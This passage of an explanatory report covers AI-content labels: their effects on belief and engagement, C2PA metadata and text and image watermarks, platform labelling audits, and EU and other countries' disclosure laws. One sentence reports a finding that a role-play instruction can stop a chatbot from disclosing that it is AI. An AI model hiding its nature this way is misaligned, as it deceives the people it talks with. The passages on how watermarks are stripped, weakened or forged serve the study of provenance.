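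By contrast, Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer found that AI labels reduced engagement with social media posts in two online experiments with almost 700 people. According to Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, labelling a post as AI-generated cut emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and about 27 for informative ones. The falls were roughly half as large when posts were labelled as only enhanced by AI.

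The results probably differ partly because the studies used different kinds of posts. Wittenberg and colleagues used striking pictures that had already circulated online, whereas an emotional post in Seeger and colleagues' experiments might show a travel influencer's sunset. An influencer's followers want contact with a person, which they lose if a machine made the post. Seeger and colleagues also compared the AI labels with a label saying that a human had created the post. Real platforms rarely display such a label, so the drop relative to an ordinary unlabeled post could well be smaller.

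All of these figures come from what people said in experiments. There is much less evidence from real platforms. *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports that posts with that label get 7% fewer comments and shares, even at the same quality. It adds that the loss disappears when people think the AI tool takes effort to use. If the 7% comes from ordinary posts, it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because creators who use AI and admit it may differ from others in their subjects, their followers and how often they post.

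Wessel also says Meta's own figures show that only about 0.006% of users, or roughly one in 17,000, engaged with its AI labels. This suggests that hardly anyone looks at any further information behind the labels. It doesn't show how many people saw a label, because someone can read one without tapping it.

Lower engagement is welcome on a fake photograph of a disaster but harms an honest illustrator. One creator who helped with the design of *Unspectacular Feed* had not disclosed using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, and worried that a label would make viewers assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

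More detail might correct that assumption, but it has drawbacks. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which news readers who saw a detailed account of how AI had contributed to an article checked its sources more often. They also trusted the outlet less and were less inclined to subscribe, even though readers said they preferred detail. Supporters of labels want people to check sources, but a publisher deciding how much to disclose may care more about subscriptions.

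### Wording, country and time

The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a 2026 meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation and possible remedies, covering 60 effects and 33,801 participants. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but the effect varied so much that the researchers advise against relying on labels alone. Corrections that people received before they saw the misinformation worked more consistently. These corrections have an advantage over a label about how content was made, because they address the claim itself.

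The wording of labels explains some of the variation in their effects. "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-generated" did in the United States, while "Misleading" and "AI-generated" did equally well in Germany. But both German labels included a sentence saying that the post contained AI media, so that experiment did not test a label that warned of harm without mentioning AI.

Vague AI labels may put people off more than clear labels or no label. In two experiments with 760 people, *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling* (Gong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that ambiguous labels made people avoid content the most. Platforms still have a reason to be vague. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info" after users complained that their pictures had been wrongly marked. The new label doesn't say that AI made the picture, but it leaves viewers to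 guess what the AI did.

There is less evidence that nationality matters. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations in Germany and 0.14 in Wittenberg and colleagues' first American experiment, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the experiments were eighteen months apart and used different pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no reliable difference between Americans and Europeans. The Chinese result does point in another direction, and the researchers link it to more favourable attitudes to AI in China, but that experiment also used health advice instead of news pictures and a red alert instead of a neutral label. Researchers would have to test the same posts and labels in several countries to separate these explanations.

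Little is known about how long the effects last. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels still influenced belief after a short, unrelated task. They point out that their experiments cannot show whether the influence lasts longer, or whether people respond less after seeing many labels. A person might remember a striking claim a week later but forget its label. Someone who sees dozens of labels a day may also stop noticing them, as the students in the app store experiment apparently did with permission warnings.

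Suspicion of AI itself may fade as well. Half of Wang and colleagues' participants read a neutral, one-paragraph explanation of generative AI before they saw the article. Their results imply that the label cut the accuracy rating by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation, but by only about 0.08 among those who had. If years of using AI have the same effect, labels will do less damage to true posts but also protect less against false ones.

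In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers added the label themselves and asked people to look at the post. On real platforms, many AI pictures reach viewers with no label.

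## Watermarks and metadata: whether the label reaches the viewer

A platform can label an AI picture only if it knows that an AI made it. The person posting the picture may not say so, so the platform's software can also look for a machine-readable mark that the image generator added when it made the picture. The mark can affect people's behaviour only after software reads it and displays a label.

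### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street and posts it on social media. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains how a label could reach the people who see it.

The generator attaches metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. The leading format is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The credentials record that an AI made the picture, and perhaps which model and when. They also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the picture, which would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. The company that runs the generator then signs all this with a private key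 that nobody else has.

When the user uploads the file, the platform's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the credentials. It checks the signature with the company's public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them, and looks for the company on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the platform can display "AI-generated" on the post.

The generator can also hide a watermark in the picture itself. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The Tree-Ring watermark, which Fritz describes, removes a pattern of rings from a frequency map of that noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then checks whether the values in those rings are unusually small. People see nothing odd in the picture, but the method somewhat reduces the quality and variety of the generator's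 pictures.

Metadata can hold a detailed record, and its signature is practically impossible to forge while the key stays secret, but it is easily separated from the picture. A watermark stays in the pixels and can survive compression or resizing, but it holds less information, and its detector sometimes makes mistakes. If a platform uses both and one fails, it may still recognise the picture from the other.

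### Where the signal gets lost

Some generators never add a mark. Even if a generator adds metadata, an editing program may drop it when saving the picture, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Many platforms strip metadata to save space or protect users' privacy. Fritz notes that C2PA credentials often exceed 10 kilobytes, which can be more than the picture they describe. Heavy editing or passing the picture through another AI model can destroy a watermark.

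If a mark survives, the platform still has to look for it, and each company's watermark needs its own detector. The platform then has to display the label where people will see it. Instagram and YouTube show some of their AI labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away.

Software can tell when someone has altered a picture but left its credentials attached, because the hash no longer matches. If the credentials are gone, the file looks like a photograph that never had them. Fritz suggests that a platform could then display "source unverifiable". But as long as most cameras don't sign their pictures, that notice would appear on nearly every genuine photograph, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

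Marks can also mislead. A valid signature proves who signed the record, but C2PA does not require anyone to check that the record is true. When Fritz finished the study in October 2025, the C2PA specification accepted signatures made with expired or revoked certificates. Researchers have also forged watermarks without knowing the key. Someone could use a forged mark to discredit a genuine recording, much as a false deepfake warning made people doubt a real confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment. A stricter watermark is harder to forge but more likely to disappear after an innocent edit.

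### Counting green words

Copying text out of a file strips its metadata, so a watermark for text has to lie in the choice of words. The best-known method is from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). At each step, a language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

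Suppose a green token and a red token each have a 50% chance of coming next. A bonus of 1 raises the green token's chance to 73%. But if the red token starts with a 99% chance, the same bonus raises the green token's chance only from 1% to 2.7%. The watermark is strongest where several words fit equally well, and it barely affects a famous quotation or a list of dates.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered a hard version that bans red tokens. The watermark can then be detected in any passage of 16 tokens or more, but the model can't use a red word even when it is obviously the right one.

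The lists change from token to token, so readers don't see a pattern. Somebody with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. In unmarked text, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, the share of green tokens should be close to the green list's share of the vocabulary. The detector measures the excess:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the average expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number.

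If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a human text of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has a *z*-score of 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 human texts of this length would score that high by chance.

That figure uses a bell curve, which is an approximation. If every token were an independent coin toss, the exact figure would be about once in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that *z*-scores cause more false alarms than the formula predicts. One reason is that real writing repeats phrases, and a repeated phrase tends to get the same colours each time, so its tokens are not independent.

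Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, *z* equals 0.3 × √*T*. A text of 800 tokens then scores 8.5, which would essentially never happen by chance, while a text of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, which would happen by chance in about one in 59 texts.

Rewriting weakens the mark too. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens and half of the new ones are green, the green count falls to about 115 and *z* to 2.1. The real loss would probably be greater, because changing a token also changes the lists for the tokens that follow it.

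Outsiders can look for this kind of watermark without the key, which helps them check a company's claim to have one. A test in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) checks whether the last few words consistently make the model more or less likely to choose particular tokens next. The test works only where several next tokens are plausible, and it can mistake some of the model's ordinary tendencies for a watermark.

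### Checking a billion texts

An error rate of one in 90,000 would be low enough for a teacher checking thirty essays, but a platform that checked a billion human texts of 200 tokens would wrongly flag about 11,000 of them. With the slightly lower threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss, a *z* above 4, it would flag about 30,000. Each false alarm could lead someone to accuse the writer of passing off a machine's work as their own.

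A flag's reliability depends on how common the watermark is. If 100 million of the billion texts carry it and the detector finds 90 million of them, about one flag in 9,000 is wrong. If 10,000 texts carry it, more than half the flags are wrong, even if the detector finds all 10,000.

The platform could raise the threshold to a *z* of 6, at which chance would produce roughly one false alarm in a billion texts. But a 200-token text would then need 143 green tokens instead of 130, so the detector would miss many more watermarked texts, especially predictable ones.

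If a platform tested every text for 20 companies' watermarks instead of one, while keeping the original threshold, it would get up to 20 times as many false alarms, or about 220,000.

### What the EU's marking rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. Pictures, video, audio and text in files such as PDFs generally need two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text outside a file can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Earlier drafts let companies use a signed certificate for text instead, according to PPC Land (2026).

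Companies must also provide a detector, usually for free. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a company may restrict its text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers may then be unable to check a text themselves, and the watermark will affect them only if an expert checks the text and publishes the result.

The marks should survive common changes such as cropping, compression, screenshots and paraphrasing, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for low error rates but don't set a number. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own tests. A company might reasonably call one false alarm in 10,000 low, but that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms in a billion texts.

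By 2 February 2027, companies that have signed the code must make it easier to check content without knowing which company's AI made it. For example, they could mark the content with a public signpost that identifies the right detector, so a platform could run one test on a text instead of 20.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies either way, and companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that signed the part on marking. TikTok, X and xAI are not on its list.

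The marking duty has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that the EU is still working on common technical standards for the marks.

These rules bind the companies that make AI systems, but platforms decide whether viewers see a label. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that the Act lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't require them.

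### Do platforms read the marks?

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether four platforms labelled new AI content. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one kind, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. Earlier in 2026, the publication Indicator had run a similar test with content from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

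| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September 2026 | Tools whose marked files the platform missed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | Kling AI |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | OpenAI, Runway, and some from Adobe and Kling AI |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | Meta AI, CapCut, Adobe, HappyHorse, Kling AI |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | Grok, Kling AI, OpenAI |

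The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Two of the 17 files, both from a tool called Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Without those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

Instagram seems to have improved greatly since Indicator's test, but the two tests used different files, which may explain some of the change. The failures are surprising because this was an easy test. The files came straight from the generators, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files even though they carried valid C2PA credentials.

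Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded copies of their posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark, so this is some evidence that a watermark can survive where metadata doesn't. If someone reposts one of these copies elsewhere, the new platform will usually have no credentials to check. Only TikTok consistently attached new marks to the posts it had labelled.

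### How many deepfakes carry a label?

To see what happens to other people's posts, the same researchers collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms at the end of August. They used 15 search terms on risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five about AI. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts for deepfakes, meaning realistic content that could pass as authentic.

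The 400 sampled posts from the risky searches included 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had an AI label from the platform, including any that the creators had switched on themselves. With so few deepfakes, the true labeling rate for posts like these could plausibly range from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they judged unclear or unmanipulated carried an AI label. The 33% is therefore the labelling rate for fakes that careful experts could recognise, and nobody knows the rate for the rest.

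Platforms labelled deepfakes much less often here than in the upload test. Some of the unlabelled deepfakes may have come from tools that add no mark, and others may have lost their marks through editing, reposting or deliberate removal. The study can't separate these causes. It also took place before the EU's marking duty applied to older AI systems, so coverage may have improved since.

Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise earlier audits that also found many AI posts without labels. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content it identified on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram. Among videos with AI hashtags, Kuipers (2025) found labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos.

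The new 33% figure covers only deepfakes on risky subjects, so it doesn't mean that labelling has got worse. Of all AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the 2026 sample, 58% had either a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. Platforms also apply a larger share of the labels automatically than they used to. In AI Forensics' study of AI-run TikTok accounts in August 2025, TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts.

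These four platforms may be ahead of many others. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that just over two-thirds of 40 popular social media platforms had explicit rules on AI content in spring 2025. Only 18 of the 40 had rules about labelling it, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary.

### Why creators keep quiet

Creators still supply about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, so their choices affect how much AI content is labelled. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) built a mathematical model in which viewers value labelled content less, and creators who hide their use of AI risk a penalty and a loss of trust.

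Suppose a label costs a creator 20% of the income from a post, and getting caught without one costs 50%. Creators then earn more on average by hiding their use of AI, unless the platform catches more than 40% of those who try. A platform that can't read the marks reliably therefore gets fewer voluntary labels too.

Platforms may also not want to catch everyone who fails to disclose AI use. In Wu and colleagues' model, as AI improves, a platform's most profitable policy shifts from strict enforcement to partial checks and finally to no enforcement. Real platforms must also consider regulators and their own reputations, but the model gives a reason to doubt that they will enforce disclosure well without outside pressure.

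### How much a missing label tells the viewer

How reasonable it is to trust unlabelled posts more (the implied authenticity effect) depends on coverage.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed are deepfakes. If the platform labels 33 of them and no genuine pictures, 67 deepfakes remain among the 967 unlabelled pictures. The chance that an unlabelled picture is a deepfake falls only from 10% to about 7%. A viewer who knew this could trust unlabelled pictures a little more, but someone who took a missing label as proof that a picture was genuine would be wrong for roughly one unlabelled picture in 14.

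Labelling more deepfakes helps, but it may not stop the people who do the most harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 deepfakes come from people who set out to deceive and remove every mark, and the platform labels the other 80. Only about 2% of unlabelled pictures are then deepfakes, so viewers have more reason than before to trust an unlabelled picture, and labels could make the deceivers' fakes more convincing.

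In the audit, deepfakes that turned up in searches for AI terms were generally labelled more often than those on risky subjects, perhaps because creators who mention AI in their captions are more willing to label their posts or leave the marks in place. Honest uses of AI may therefore be labelled more often than deceptive ones. If so, labels could reduce discernment.

Detectors and platforms could at least report "no AI mark found" rather than "not AI," because a test for a mark can't establish that AI wasn't involved.

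Another approach is to mark genuine photographs. Fritz describes work by Truepic, a company that authenticates images, and the chipmaker Qualcomm on phones that sign each photograph when it is taken and include the time and place. A viewer could then look for proof that a camera took the picture, instead of relying on the absence of an AI label. But a phone would also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture. And if someone posts an old photograph as new, the signature helps only viewers who check the date.

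## The European AI icon and the disclosure laws of other countries

A hidden watermark helps viewers only if somebody turns it into a visible label, and legislators have begun to decide who must do that. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed and release them under their own name, must add machine-readable marks and make chatbots disclose that they are AI. Deployers, which use the systems professionally, must label deepfakes and some published text, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features.

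### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that its purpose is to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. An identity disclosure may not be enough to achieve this. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a campaign chatbot was as persuasive with a similar notice as without one.

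Article 50 sets no format for the disclosure, so a company can use a banner, a greeting or a spoken sentence. The Commission does not accept a tone on its own, a line in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant", or a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs". A customer who phones her electricity supplier should hear something like "This is an AI-powered assistant" before she starts discussing her bill. If the supplier had the assistant built and runs it under its own name, it is the provider and must make sure callers are told.

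One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. A call about an unpaid bill might well qualify, which would give the woman a second chance to hear the notice she missed while looking for her account number. The Commission also warns against giving so many disclosures that people stop noticing them.

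Providers must also make their systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. Gausen and colleagues showed that an instruction to play a character can easily suppress this disclosure, so a provider that lets business customers write such instructions may have to override them.

The duty covers only direct exchanges with AI. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer need not be told. The Commission's examples of interactive systems include humanoid robots and robotic pets but not self-driving cars, and a pedestrian has no conversation with a car that slows down for him.

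There are two exceptions. The first lets police and other authorities use undercover AI where the law authorises it, though not on a public line for reporting crimes. The second applies where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers and a character in a single-player video game both qualify. A helpdesk chatbot and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real one do not.

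A provider also can't rely on the exception if its audience includes children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious. Most consumer chatbots therefore need a notice, although 98% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised the AI without one. The notice is for the few people who wouldn't recognise the AI, and they may be the easiest to mislead. Any benefit to them would barely change an average taken over all users.

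### Deepfakes and articles nobody has checked

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented customer in an advertisement counts, while an elephant driving a car doesn't. The definition applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. Colour correction is exempt, but deployers must label an AI picture that makes a product look better than it is.

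The largest gap in the AI Act's labelling rules is that people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity and post them on social media do not have to label them, although people who regularly earn money that way do. The Act also places no labelling duty on platforms that only host the posts, and it exempts deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. Many of the unlabelled deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found at the end of August may therefore have been lawful.

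Art, satire and fiction are subject to a lighter rule. Their makers must still disclose a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. The lighter rule doesn't cover a video in the style of a shopping channel with simulated customers, or works that both inform and entertain.

The duty applies to text only when somebody publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

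This exemption could make the label more useful than a label on all AI text. If publishers comply, only AI-written articles that no editor has checked will carry the mark, so a larger share of false claims than of true ones should be labelled, which is the condition under which labels improve discernment. But the mark reads only "AI", so readers have to guess why they should be careful. "No editor has checked this article" would be more useful because it gives the reason. Readers also can't infer from a missing label that a human wrote the article.

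The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Anyone affected by a breach can complain to the authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower.

### Three icons for content

The EU's icons belong to the code of practice that Bontcheva, Bechmann and four other independent experts drafted, with more than 187 participants from industry, research, civil society and governments. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when to use each one:

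| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI played some part, or the publisher adds its own words | A deepfake video captioned "voices generated with", followed by the icon |
| AI GENERATED | AI made everything, apart from the prompt | A fake video of a politician |
| AI MODIFIED | AI altered something a person had made | A photograph of an empty flat with furniture added by AI |

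All three are for deepfakes and public-interest text, not general signs that an AI is present or acting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the "AI generated" badge on a chatbot, but the EU designed it for content. Article 50 has no official icon for a chat window, a robot or a voice on the phone. The Commission recommends standard labels for interactive systems where they are available, so for now each company chooses its own.

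Even for content, the icons are optional, and companies that sign the code may use their own equivalent label. The Commission warns that displaying an icon doesn't prove that a company has complied with the law.

### What signatories must do

The code commits signatories to a label whose main visual element is the capital letters "AI", equal in height. Size, colour and typeface may vary as long as people can read and recognise the label. The code only encourages signatories to say whether AI generated or modified the content and to explain what the AI changed, for example that it altered a face.

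People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking or looking for it. It should be part of the content, or appear to be, and sit where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner. Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels in a post's description, which would not meet this standard. However, whoever made the deepfake has to label it, not the platform hosting it.

Bontcheva and colleagues account for people who start watching or listening partway through. A deepfake video must carry the label at the beginning, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals, and they encourage keeping it on screen throughout. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, in English or the language of the recording, with reminders in long or live programmes where appropriate. For text, the label goes near the headline or at the top.

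These rules deal thoroughly with the first two of the five steps, presence and notice, but do much less about understanding. According to the code, the disclosure is meant to inform people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. Yet participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments found that labels about origin helped them judge truth, and the letters "AI" do nothing to prevent people from using the label that way.

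### What the Commission's tests found

The Commission had the icons tested in several member states. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, the tests covered whether people noticed, recognised and understood various designs, and how the designs affected trust and the perceived authenticity of the content. People noticed all the designs well, but versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said that explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The Commission makes the stronger claim that adding a text label to the basic icon improved performance on all measures.

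Neither account names the countries or gives the number of participants, the questions or the scores. According to the code, the findings and methodology will be made public. The scores matter because a statistically significant improvement may be small. If 1,000 people saw each version, and 90% understood the icon alone and 93% understood the icon with a word, the difference would be statistically significant, but few publishers would redesign their pages for it. An average for several countries could also hide a country where many people misread the letters, as in the invented example of the "do not enter" sign.

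The finding is still plausible, because people need less teaching to understand a word than an abstract sign. Helberger and colleagues describe the assumption that a machine made everything, and the word "modified" also corrects that assumption.

But the published measures stop before behaviour. They don't show whether anyone checked a claim, or declined to share it, because of the icon.

The code leaves the words optional, which is odd if they help. Copyright may be one reason. In PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, the law firm Bird & Bird points out that "generated" can imply that no human author was involved, and copyright doesn't protect work without one. A publisher forced to choose between the two words might weaken its claim to the picture. That risk matters to publishers, but it doesn't affect which label viewers understand best.

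### AI, IA or KI

In the first draft, which an Italian legal site carries as the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the drafters asked for feedback on a common icon, including an audio version. For the interim, they proposed a two-letter abbreviation that could follow the local language (AI in English, KI in German, IA in French or Spanish).

The final code requires the English letters unless a national language law forbids them. Local letters are easier to understand the first time, particularly for people who read no English. But a single pair of letters gives people across the EU the same sign to learn, and it stays correct when a German video reaches a viewer in Spain. With local letters, Polish would need SI and Greek ΤΝ, so a traveller could meet half a dozen versions of the same sign.

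The exception for national laws may bring back some of that variety. France, for example, has required French in advertising and product information since 1994, though a regulator or court would have to decide whether two letters in an icon break that rule.

By the second draft, in March 2026, the experts were promoting an EU icon as a way to simplify compliance. They had collected comments through a survey, meetings and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026). Disagreements continued into the last round. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* reports that companies objected to the burden and to overly prescriptive rules, while civil society groups and researchers wanted clearer and more consistent disclosure.

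### Should a label say how AI was used?

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, proposed in its comments on the code that the EU use a quality label rather than an origin label. The label would include information on how the publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had to keep the content sincere. A newspaper could then show that a journalist had checked an AI-written summary, which the label "AI generated" doesn't convey.

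AlgoSoc argues that such a label would reduce the penalty honest publishers face for disclosing AI use. It might also stop people from assuming that anything unlabelled is human work. In support, AlgoSoc cites Scharowski and colleagues (2023), who found that certification labels could increase people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

More trust is an improvement only if the certified content deserves it, and somebody would have to check that. The history of browser marks is discouraging, because hardly anyone missed the certified company names when browsers removed them, and most people read too much into the padlock. A quality label that publishers awarded to themselves would be even easier to abuse, since a publisher of propaganda could also write a convincing description of its safeguards.

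In another submission, AlgoSoc notes that different kinds of content may need different designs, and cites research in which labels on AI-made political parodies improved people's comprehension. Viewers of the parodies needed to know that the scene wasn't real, and the label gave them that information. The same label doesn't help people reading a news summary, who need to know whether anyone checked the facts.

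Industry wanted less labelling rather than more informative labelling. CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) warns that users will tire of labels. CCIA Europe is a trade association whose members would have to comply, so it has an obvious interest, but the worry is reasonable given how quickly the students in the app store experiment stopped responding to permission warnings. The final code partly addresses this worry by limiting labels to deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text.

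### Rules in China, California, South Korea and India

China acted earlier than the EU, and its rules cover more. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, come with a mandatory technical standard that fixes the wording and size of labels. California's AI Transparency Act, amended in October 2025, puts its main duties on the makers of large image, video and audio generators. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and India amended its rules for internet intermediaries the following month. The table describes these versions, so a company would have to check for later amendments.

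| Place | What needs a mark people can perceive | Form | Who must act | Since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Deepfakes, and public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility | Clear at first exposure; the official icon is optional | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes from services that could confuse the public | "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus a Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised"; audio may use a rhythm | AI services, platforms and people who post | 1 September 2025 | No separate fine; other laws apply |
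| California | Images, video and audio, if the user chooses | Clear, conspicuous and hard to remove | Providers of generators with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
| South Korea | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Users must be able to recognise it clearly | Businesses that offer AI products or services | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for not telling users in advance that a service uses AI |
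| India | Synthetic audio and visual content that could pass as real | Prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start | Services that generate content, and large social media platforms | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

California's rule is the weakest for viewers. AI companies must offer users a visible label, but users can decline it, and anyone who wants to deceive people will. Only the hidden mark is compulsory, so viewers' protection depends on whether platforms read it. The 2025 amendment requires large platforms to start showing the information in these marks on 1 January 2027.

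In South Korea, AI output that nobody would mistake for reality can carry an invisible mark instead of a visible one, if the service tells users about it. The law doesn't cover people who only use AI tools, such as film-makers. The government promised at least a year without fines, and even the maximum fine would be small for a large company.

A platform that breaks India's rules can lose its legal protection and become liable for its users' posts, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine. Large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. The government first proposed that a label cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of a recording, but the final rules require only that it be prominent.

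China did keep a minimum size. The letters on a picture must be at least 5% as tall as its shorter side, so a picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high needs text at least 54 pixels tall. For audio, a service can use a spoken notice or the sound pattern short-long-short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code. Listeners who don't know Morse code have to learn what the pattern means, as they would with any other abstract sign.

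Chinese platforms must also show how sure they are that a file is AI-generated. They label it as AI-generated if its hidden data identifies it as such, "possibly" generated if only the uploader has declared it, and "suspected" if the platform has only found traces of AI. No EU icon expresses this kind of doubt. The Chinese labels are more honest than a simple yes or no, though viewers may not realise that "possibly" and "suspected" rest on different evidence.

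Disclosure rules for conversations with AI also differ. South Korean businesses must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law doesn't require a notice for bots used for other purposes, and it probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls, because it applies only to online communication.

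### One video under several laws

Suppose an advertising agency makes a realistic video of an invented doctor recommending a vitamin. In Paris, the video needs a disclosure that the doctor is artificial, probably with the letters "AI". In Shanghai, it needs "AI" and a Chinese word for "generated". In Los Angeles, the agency can decline the visible label that the video generator offers, but laws on misleading advertising still apply.

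A traveller can probably work out what an unfamiliar label means, especially if it contains the letters "AI", but a missing label is harder to interpret. Someone from Shanghai, used to labels on everything from chatbot text to virtual scenes, might assume that an unlabelled video in Los Angeles is real. In the EU, the same person could read an unlabelled article that AI wrote and an editor checked, and assume that a human wrote it. *Messages from Brussels* (2026), from the European internet policy forum EuroDIG, warns that people may take unlabelled material to be truthful, and that they interpret labels differently depending on their background.

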